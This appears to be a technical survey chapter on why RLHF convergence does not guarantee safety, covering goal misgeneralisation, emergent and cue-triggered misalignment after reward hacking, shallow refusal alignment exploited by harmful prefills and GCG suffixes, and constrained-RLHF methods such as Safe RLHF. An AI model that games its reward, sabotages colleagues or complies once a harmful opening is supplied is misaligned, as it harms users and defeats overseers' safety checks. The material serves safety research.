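Developers can use the simpler bound if they test the finished policy on fresh prompts. For a fixed number of responses, this bound is tightest with one response per prompt, because repeated responses to one prompt give no evidence about others. Neither bound involves the gradient. Both hold for a policy halfway through training as well as for a converged one, so convergence does not strengthen the guarantee.

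### Goal misgeneralisation

The sampling term no longer applies when users send prompts from a different distribution. In the example, even ten million copies of the chat prompt would provide no information about the form.

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem before they applied RLHF to chatbots. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

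This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, but the two have different remedies. The CoinRun agent's reward was already correct, so a better reward model would not have helped, but training on levels with the coin in varied places probably would have.

### Safe in chat, unsafe at work

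The language-model evidence closest to the two-prompt example comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design. Anthropic's researchers gave models information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents in earlier training. They then ran reinforcement learning on production coding tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in tests unrelated to the tasks.

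Anthropic's team next tried to remove the misalignment with RLHF on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. However, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks instead of just conversing, though less remained on other tests. A developer who looked only at chats would have concluded that the RLHF had worked.

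The study does not perfectly isolate the effect of prompt coverage, because the misalignment came from a faulty coding reward. The relevant evidence is from the RLHF stage, where training succeeded on the kind of prompt it used but the improvement only partly carried over to other kinds.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used open models to try to reproduce the link between cheating and misalignment. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat at most of the KL penalty strengths tested. When the models knew about the loopholes only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

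The runs that learned to cheat from documents then had misalignment rates between 5.7% and 12.8%, averaged over six tests. Most of the misalignment came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which one run of the smaller Olmo model reached 65% and a second run with a different random seed reached 39%. A control run of that model with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned, which weakens the comparison. In other runs that combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

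*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, reports a similar mixture with supervised training. Training on demonstrations of harmless cheating led models to cheat in new ways and, in some cases, to become more broadly misaligned. Cheating therefore seems to spread to similar tasks fairly reliably, while the spread to general misconduct depends on the model and the training. The open-model experiments did not include a later round of RLHF, so they neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's finding about agentic tests.

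Golechha and colleagues found that a KL penalty of $\beta=0.02$ did not prevent cheating in the larger Olmo model, but made the model omit the cheating from its written reasoning more often than training without a penalty did. They hypothesise that this is connected with the lower misalignment they saw.

### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in smaller experiments where they controlled the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which earlier work had found to cause emergent misalignment, and then fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. When they then asked it eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. But when they used a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string, which made the conversation look a little like the insecure-code data, the rate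 was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples were in the same training set. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes with a poisonous ingredient, all for fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction and less than 0.4% of the time without it.

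Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Later training on ordinary chat corrects the general tendencies but does not necessarily erase the context-specific ones. The parameters $u$ and $v$ behave in much the same way.

Conditional behaviour can persist through safety training. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger was present. Under some conditions, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. If the trigger never appears in the safety-training prompts, the model's response to it does not affect the objective.

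Testers who do not know the training data will also struggle to guess the cue. In one of the experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained models with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters. Some of those models later adopted the unwanted persona when a system prompt forbade unexpected characters. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so how often RLHF creates such cues is still an open question.

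### The first few tokens of a response

Because a language model writes token by token, each partial response serves as part of the prompt for the next token. Training covers a partial response only as often as the policy produces it. Write $s$ for a partial response and $a$ for a possible next token. With separate logits for each, the earlier formula for the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{s,a}} = \pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(G(s,a)-G(s)\big)$$

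where $G(s)$ is the average penalised reward of complete responses that begin with $s$, and $G(s,a)$ the average for those that continue with $a$. The factor $\pi(s)$ is the probability of getting as far as $s$. Once a policy almost always opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, that factor is close to zero for every other opening.

Suppose that after beginning its answer with "Sure", the reference policy complies with a harmful request 99% of the time and otherwise backs out. Suppose also that complying has a reward of −10 and backing out a reward of 0.5. At $\beta=0.5$, the exact optimum would comply after "Sure" only about once in 13 million times. But if the trained policy says "Sure" once in a million responses and still complies 99% of the time when it does, that flaw lowers the objective by only 0.000008, which no developer would notice. A user who can supply the opening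 word would still get compliance almost every time.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in released models and called it shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They measured the KL divergence between aligned models and their unaligned base models at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, most of the divergence was in the first few tokens. Later in the answers, the aligned models predicted much the same text as the base models.

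Qi and colleagues also tested how much a refusal opening alone reduces harmful answers. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, without any safety training. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When they instead started the aligned models' answers with the opening tokens of a harmful response, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to more than 50%.

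Qi and colleagues attribute the limited effect of training beyond a response's opening to the data. In supervised fine-tuning, human writers rarely produce a response that starts to comply and then refuses. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy writes, so a policy that always opens with a refusal hardly ever loses reward for what it would have written after a different opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) adds a cause that lies in the gradient. Language models tend to continue as they began, so after "I cannot help with", the base model already expects the rest of a refusal. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This gradient is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99.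 The opening of a refusal therefore gets nearly all the training signal.

To turn this into a theorem, Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position $t_c$ the base model gives every next token in the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They then argue as follows:

1. At those late positions, the derivatives of the next-token probabilities with respect to the logits have a total size below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
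2. If the logits change at a bounded rate with the parameters, the derivatives with respect to the parameters are of the same order.
3. One training step therefore barely changes the late probabilities, so the assumption still holds afterwards with a slightly larger $\epsilon$.
4. Repeating the argument over a fixed number of steps keeps the late positions close to the base model throughout.

The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, not reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It also requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the parameters move in total, so it applies to a modest amount of training, not to training to convergence. The assumption is an idealisation, since the late probabilities in the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured levelled off at around 0.5, where $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1 and the bound is weak. The probabilities did rise sharply after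 the opening, which supports the general mechanism but not the exact theorem.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all concentrate their gradients on early tokens, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction. For RLHF, the factor $\pi(s)$ probably explains this concentration more directly.

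A model can still produce harmful text after beginning with a longer refusal. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at random points, added a short harmful passage and let the model continue. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B each produced harmful text in more than 75% of cases.

### How far safety training carries over

Safety training can still work on prompts it did not include. Qi and colleagues found that the aligned Llama model gave harmful answers to none of the 330 harmful requests and the aligned Gemma model to 2.1%, compared with 68.6% and 85.4% for the base models. The training data presumably did not contain those requests word for word, so refusal generalised very well within the usual format of a user asking and a model answering.

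In the tests by Dubiński and colleagues, a GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the Python instruction. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples gave them 0.41% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training, but chat data without any coding cue seem to have removed most of the misaligned behaviour that the cue brings out.

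Lyu and colleagues measured transfer directly by training Llama 2 7B Chat to recover from harmful passages in one place and testing it in another. The figures are for harmful passages of 25 tokens:

| Safety training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recovery from passages at random points | 6.5% | 2.7% |

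Training on harmful openings removed about three-quarters of the failures inside refusals, which that training had not covered, and a larger share of the failures on the openings themselves. No one could have predicted from the training objective how much of the improvement would transfer.

The model trained on random points also resisted quite different attacks, none of which were included in its extra training. On 200 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, the success rate of GCG, which appends an optimised string to the request, fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The success rates of two methods in which another language model rewrites the request fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1% each. These figures compare the new model with the original Llama 2 7B Chat, not with one given the same amount of ordinary refusal training, so some of the gain may come simply from more safety data.

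## Average utility, rare harm and explicit safety constraints

Suppose the learned reward is correct, training covers every prompt users send, and the policy is the exact regularised optimum on all of them. The policy then has the best available trade-off between average utility and KL divergence. The last step of the inference, from high average utility to harm that is rare enough, can still fail, depending on what "rare enough" means.

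### Three safety standards

Write $c(x,y)$ for the harm that a response does, with $c=0$ for a harmless response. A developer could set any of these standards:

1. Expected harm stays below a limit: $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]\le d$.
2. The probability of harm stays below a limit on each prompt: $P_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)>0]\le\delta$ for every $x$ in a stated set.
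3. No harm occurs on any prompt in a stated set, so the probability is exactly zero.

Suppose that users send two prompts equally often and that each harmful response does 10 units of harm. An old policy responds harmfully 4% of the time on both prompts, so its expected harm per response is 0.4 units. A new policy responds harmfully 0% of the time on the first prompt and 6% on the second, so its expected harm is 0.3 units. The new policy has lower expected harm, but it violates a limit of 5% per prompt that the old policy meets. A policy can also lower expected harm while making harm more frequent, by replacing a severe response with several mild ones.

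If harm is never negative, expected harm limits the overall probability of serious harm. By Markov's inequality, a policy with an expected harm of 0.3 can do 10 or more units of harm in at most 3% of responses. The inequality doesn't apply when harmless responses count as negative harm, as they do in some of the methods below.

### A floor under every probability

The regularised optimum cannot meet the third standard if the reference policy gives any harmful response with positive probability. The normaliser $Z$ in its formula is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so it is at most $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, and therefore

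$$\pi^*(y) \;\ge\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta} \;\ge\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$$

Language models give every text some probability, and no reward with a finite range can reduce that probability to zero. Removing a response completely requires something outside the objective, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs.

In the three-response example, suppose the learned reward for C now equals its true utility of −10. The rewards span a range of 11, so at $\beta=2$ the floor on C's probability is $0.01\times e^{-5.5}\approx0.000041$. The exact probability is 0.000045, or about 450 dangerous answers in ten million. Average true utility is 0.831, and C lowers it by only about 0.0005, so these answers would be very hard to detect from the average.

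### Lowering beta

A developer could reply that $\beta$ is simply too large. Halving it squares the factor $e^{-(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$, so the floor falls very quickly. If the reward is right, this works:

| $\beta$ | C when its learned reward is −10 | C when its learned reward is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 in ten million | 2.9% |
| 1 | 2 in ten million | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 270 billion | 42% |

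One in 270 billion is negligible for most purposes. But a smaller $\beta$ also amplifies errors in the reward, as in the original example (last column).

Suppose that all prompts resemble this one, and that the reward model gives C a score of 3 on a small share of them and −10 on the rest. Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 1 reduces the overall rate of C only if that share is below about one prompt in 1,150. If the reward model overrates C on 1% of prompts, the same change raises the overall rate from 0.03% to 0.08%, and lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises it to 0.42%. A smaller $\beta$ therefore reduces rare harm only when the reward model almost never overrates a harmful response.

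### A separate model for harm

A more targeted remedy is to add a limit on harm to the objective. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this by separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators ranked pairs of responses on each quality independently and labelled every response safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

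Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they limited the average instead. With the KL penalty included, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

where $c$ is now the learned cost. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a price. The policy trains on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ sets how much reward one unit of cost takes away. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, never below zero, while the average cost is under the limit.

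Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08% to 2.45% on a set of evaluation prompts, according to human annotators. The constraint does not account for all of this reduction, because from the second round on the researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions. But they also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

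### What constrained convergence establishes

Here convergence does tell the developer something about safety. After each policy update, the multiplier changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)\big)$$

with step size $\eta>0$. It stays where it is in only two cases: either $\mathbb{E}[c]=d$, or $\lambda=0$ and $\mathbb{E}[c]\le d$. So if the policy and the multiplier have both stopped moving, the expected learned cost on the training prompts is within the limit. This is true even if the policy is stuck at a poor local optimum, because it follows from the multiplier's update alone. A zero policy gradient with a multiplier that is still rising gives no such assurance.

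In practice, developers estimate the expected cost from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. That guarantee still concerns the average cost predicted by a learned model, and cost models make errors just as reward models do.

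A limit on average cost can permit a lot of harm even when the cost model assigns that harm a high cost. Suppose the model assigns costs of 10 to C and −1 to each of A and B, and the limit is zero. The policy meets the limit if C makes up no more than one response in eleven. If the learned reward for C is again 3 and $\beta=0.5$, the constraint lowers C from 42% to that limit, 9.1%, with a multiplier of about 0.09. Average true utility is −0.09, still far below the reference policy's 0.695. If the costs were instead 1 for harmful responses and 0 for harmless ones, the average cost would equal the rate of harm, and the developer could set the limit at a tolerable rate.

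When a safety constraint limits only the average cost of a model's responses, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although its second response is unsafe. They also found the effect in a released Safe RLHF model, whose average cost on test prompts was −12.50 even though 9.4% of its responses had a cost above zero.

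### A problem with two responses

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an even smaller case. There is one prompt with two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero. If $p$ is the probability of the first response, this requires

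$$-0.7\,p+0.3\,(1-p)\ge0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le0.3$$

The reference policy has $p=0.3$, and $\beta=0.05$. Without the constraint, the optimal policy would give the unsafe response every time except about five in a billion. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the constraint, the combined score of the unsafe response exceeds that of the safe response by $(1-0.7\lambda)-0.3\lambda=1-\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the scores are equal, so the optimal policy is the reference policy, which meets the constraint exactly.

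This policy is the global solution of the constrained problem. The policy gradient is zero, the multiplier has stopped changing, and both scores are correct by assumption. Still, 30% of the policy's responses fall short of the safety limit.

Standard training may not reach this solution. Li, Ju and Shroff report that ordinary updates of the policy and the multiplier failed to converge here with a step size of 0.6 for each. A short calculation suggests why. Let $s$ be the distance of the policy's log-odds from their value at the solution, and $\ell$ the same for the multiplier. Close to the solution, updating both at once with the natural-gradient rule used in the paper gives

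$$s' = 0.97\,s-0.6\,\ell, \qquad \ell' = \ell+0.126\,s$$

These equations describe a spiral that widens by about 2% per update. If the multiplier update uses the policy's new log-odds instead of the old ones, the spiral narrows by about 1.5% per update, so whether training converges in this problem depends on the order of the updates.

Theorists can often prove that the average of all the policies along such a path is close to optimal, but developers deploy the last policy, not the average. Li, Ju and Shroff therefore correct each update with a prediction of the next gradient and prove that the last policy converges. They make three main assumptions:

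- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every response at least some fixed positive probability.

For a neural network policy, convergence proofs also require the log-probabilities to change gradually with the parameters, and they show only that training comes within some distance of the solution. The assumption about the reference policy means that every harmful response has at least some minimum positive probability.

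### Limits on single responses and on the tail

Peng and colleagues penalise only positive costs, replacing $\mathbb{E}[c]$ with $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]$, so safe responses have a penalty of zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. In their test with Alpaca-7B, 3.9% of responses exceeded the limit, compared with 9.4% for Safe RLHF. Those figures come from the cost model used in training, so they are a generous measure. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72% of the new model's responses safe and 51% of the Safe RLHF model's.

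Peng and colleagues aim for the constraint $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]\le0$, which amounts to the third standard for learned cost. Because of the probability floor, no language model that gives some harmful response a positive probability can satisfy it. Slater's condition also fails, since this average can never be below zero, so they do not treat their penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier. The weight can only rise, and they cap it to keep it manageable. If training levels off with the weight at its cap, the policy still has not reached zero harm.

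Other successors of Safe RLHF look at the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want the trained policy to exceed every cost threshold no more often than the reference policy does, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. That would rule out paying for a few disasters with many slightly safer answers. However, their training constraint is weaker than the condition. Write $Q(q)$ for the cost below which a fraction $q$ of responses fall. The constraint is

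$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

This measure adds up the improvements and leaves out the deteriorations. If every response of the reference policy has a cost of 1, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99% of responses and 100 in the other 1% scores 0.99, where the maximum is 1 if costs cannot be negative. Chittepu and colleagues note that a high value does not by itself prove dominance. In their experiments, however, the method produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on prompts from a different benchmark.

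Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which replaces the average over all responses with the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). The developer has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the rarity of the harm. For the policy that gave C 450 times in ten million, the worst 1% of responses average a true utility of 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 of a refusal, while the worst 0.01% average about −4.2.

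### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, do without the changing multiplier. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\;0\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. The penalty applies to the average cost, and they state that the method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. A constraint on every response would, in their view, make optimisation brittle.

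They prove that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, an optimal policy for this problem exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ and has at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The first part follows by contradiction, because a policy that exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$ would score less than $R_{\max}-\lambda\varepsilon\le0$, while the best policy within the limit scores at least zero.

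The last claim requires rewards that are never negative, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a harmless one has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0. For $\varepsilon=0.6$, the theorem requires $\lambda\ge1.67$. At $\lambda=1.67$, always giving the harmful response scores −0.67 and always giving the harmless one scores −1, so the optimal policy always gives the harmful response and exceeds the cost limit by 1. Doubling the required $\lambda$ repairs the proof. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which Pandit and colleagues add in training.

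A more serious problem with inferring safety from convergence is that the theorem covers global optima, not stationary points. If a network almost always gives one harmful response, the gradients of both reward and cost can be tiny, so training stalls there whatever the value of $\lambda$. Safe RLHF could stall at the same policy, but the developer would see its multiplier keep rising. With a fixed penalty, the developer has to measure the average cost separately.

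With a large penalty of $\lambda=30$, all the responses that Pandit and colleagues tested were within the limit, but many became much less helpful. They also trained a more accurate cost model on direct safe or unsafe labels instead of comparisons, but human reviewers judged 56 of the 898 responses that it passed to be unsafe.

Their paper also gives a guarantee for individual responses. After training, the system generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times any cost above the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit, rewards are never negative and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ in learned cost, whether or not training converged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward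 against cost during generation.

### Staying within the limit throughout training

With a changing multiplier, the policy can break the limit many times before it settles. This matters if people see or use the intermediate versions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep every version within the limit by adding a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

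$$V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_i\log\big(V_{g_i}(\theta)-b_i\big)$$

Here $V_r$ is expected helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ is the expected score on the $i$-th measure of harmlessness, $b_i$ is the minimum acceptable score, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. As a score approaches its minimum, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity and its gradient pushes the policy away from that minimum.

The method uses no reward or cost model. Evaluators judge whether responses are acceptable, and they compare responses from the current policy with those from slightly altered copies to estimate the gradient. Because these estimates are noisy, the algorithm uses a value near the low end of the plausible range for each safety margin, and it limits each step so that no margin can shrink by more than half. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training, including the altered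 copies, stays within the safety limits.

The proof requires a starting policy that meets every limit by a known margin. It also assumes that response probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that evaluators' answers follow a known statistical formula. Whenever some margins are small, there must also be a direction that improves all of them at once. Showing that training also ends near the best permitted policy requires further assumptions about the policy class.

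In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version with a changing multiplier exceeded the limit at 43.5% of steps, by its estimated margins, while the barrier method never did. The barrier method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the multiplier version reached 2.94. The test trained only eight parameters and used a model to simulate the evaluators. At the stated settings, a full run of 300 steps requires about 157 million simulated judgements, far more than anyone could collect from people.

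The limits still apply to expected scores. In the two-response problem, the policy could give the unsafe response 29% of the time at every step of a run without breaking the limit.

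## When success at optimisation is evidence of alignment

Convergence can support a claim about how a policy behaves if developers also know something about the reward model's errors. Several theorems bound how much true utility a policy can lose, given a bound on those errors. They differ in what developers would have to measure, and some hold whether or not training has converged.

### A limit on the largest error

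Suppose that the learned reward differs from true utility by at most $m$ on every response. Write $J_r$ for the KL-regularised objective with the learned reward, $J_u$ for the same objective with true utility, and $\pi_r$ and $\pi_u$ for the policies that maximise them. For any policy the two objectives differ by at most $m$, so

$$J_u(\pi_r)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_r)-m\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_u)-m\;\ge\;J_u(\pi_u)-2m$$

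Optimising the learned reward therefore leaves the policy at most $2m$ below the maximum of the true objective. The middle step holds because $\pi_r$ maximises $J_r$, so this result depends on successful optimisation. If training stops $\varepsilon$ short of the maximum of $J_r$, the bound becomes $2m+\varepsilon$, and a small gradient does not show that $\varepsilon$ is small.

With $m=0.1$, the limit is 0.2. The loss is usually much smaller because it equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_u)$, which is at most $m^2/(2\beta)$ for two such reweightings of the same reference policy. At $\beta=0.5$, this bound is 0.01.

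A limit on every error also limits rare harm, which none of the other conditions below does. By the closed form, $\pi_r$ gives any response at most $e^{2m/\beta}$ times as often as $\pi_u$ does. For $m=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the factor is about 1.5. If the true optimum gives the dangerous answer C once in 270 billion responses, the learned optimum gives it at most once in 180 billion. This bound holds only for the exact optimum. A policy with a shortfall of 0.01 is within 0.02 nats of $\pi_r$, and the binary KL bound allows it to give C in up to 0.11% of responses.

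To use this result, developers would need to bound the error on every response, including those nobody has sampled. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects uniform bounds as a basis for a theory of reward hacking, because in many realistic cases the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. In the three-response example, the learned reward is right for A and B and 13 too high for C. Subtracting 6.5 from every learned reward, which doesn't affect training, gives $m=6.5$. The result then guarantees that optimisation lowers utility by at most 13, which is more than the difference in utility between the best and worst responses.

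### Errors with light tails

A weaker assumption concerns how the errors are distributed over the reference policy's responses. Let $\epsilon=r-u$ be the signed error and $\bar\epsilon$ its average under the reference policy. The error is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{t(\epsilon-\bar\epsilon)}\big]\le e^{t^2s^2/2}\quad\text{for every } t$$

which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The change of measure that Aouad and colleagues apply to true reward then limits how much the average error can grow, to $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Subtracting that from the gain in learned reward gives

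$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[u]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If the learned reward has risen by 1, $s$ is 0.2 and the divergence is 2 nats, then true utility has risen by at least 0.6. This holds for any policy, whether or not it has converged.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the square-root bound for the reward itself, and applying it to the error gives the version above. Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm cannot beat the bound, because the bound depends only on the tails under the reference policy. He also proves that, under fairly general conditions on the reward, best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of at most $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ nats. Choosing the best of 16 responses therefore has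 a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, so the average error can grow by at most $1.92\,s$, a limit that anyone who knows $s$ can calculate before generating any text.

The difficulty is estimating $s$, which can be far larger than the standard deviation of the error because a few nats of KL divergence are enough to make a rare response common. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 13 and scores the rest correctly. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.013, but the smallest valid $s$ is about 2.5. A developer who rated 100,000 responses would have a 90% chance of seeing no error and so estimating $s$ as zero.

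In the original three-response example, the standard deviation of the error is 1.3 and $s$ is about 4.2. At $\beta=0.5$, the learned reward rises by 0.97. The result guarantees only that true utility falls by no more than about 6, and in this example it falls by 4.4.

### Rewards that correlate

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan note that designers choose a proxy that tracks the real goal within the ordinary range of behaviour they have in mind. The paper therefore calls a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with true reward is positive under a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy had.

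The main theorem follows from a short argument. Rescale learned reward and true utility so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results $X$ and $Y$. The part of $X$ that $\rho Y$ does not account for, $X-\rho Y$, has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the trained policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Rearranging gives

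$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

True utility has therefore risen whenever the gain in learned reward exceeds the square-root term. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\chi^2=4$, this threshold is 0.87 standard deviations. For comparison, Mroueh's bounds put the divergence of best-of-9 sampling below 4. No policy at $\chi^2=4$ can raise the learned reward by more than 2 standard deviations, so the threshold is about 44% of the largest possible gain. With $\rho=0.5$, it is 87%.

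In the three-response example, the large error on C makes the correlation −0.49, even though the reward model ranks 96% of distinct pairs correctly. The learned reward is therefore not a correlated proxy, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The picture changes if the reference policy gives C only once in 10,000 responses, with B making up the difference. The correlation is then 0.875, and the theorem works remarkably well:

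| $\beta$ | Learned gain (SDs) | Threshold (SDs) | Guaranteed change in true utility | Actual change | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.18 | at least +0.046 | +0.054 | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | at least +0.023 | +0.024 | 0.73% |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 5.04 | no gain guaranteed | −0.995 | 10.4% |

The guarantee no longer applies at $\beta=0.3$, where true utility has collapsed. But the theorem concerns only average utility. At $\beta=0.5$ it correctly guarantees an improvement even though the dangerous answer has become 73 times as common, so a developer who needs to limit the probability of harm could not use it.

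The correlation is also hard to measure. If people rate 1,000 responses from this reference policy, there is a 90% chance that none of them is C. On A and B the learned reward is exactly right, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the threshold 0. The developer would then approve the policy at $\beta=0.3$. (With many prompts there is a further complication. Comparisons leave the level of the scores open separately for each prompt, so developers should subtract each prompt's average before computing the correlation.)

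### Five environments

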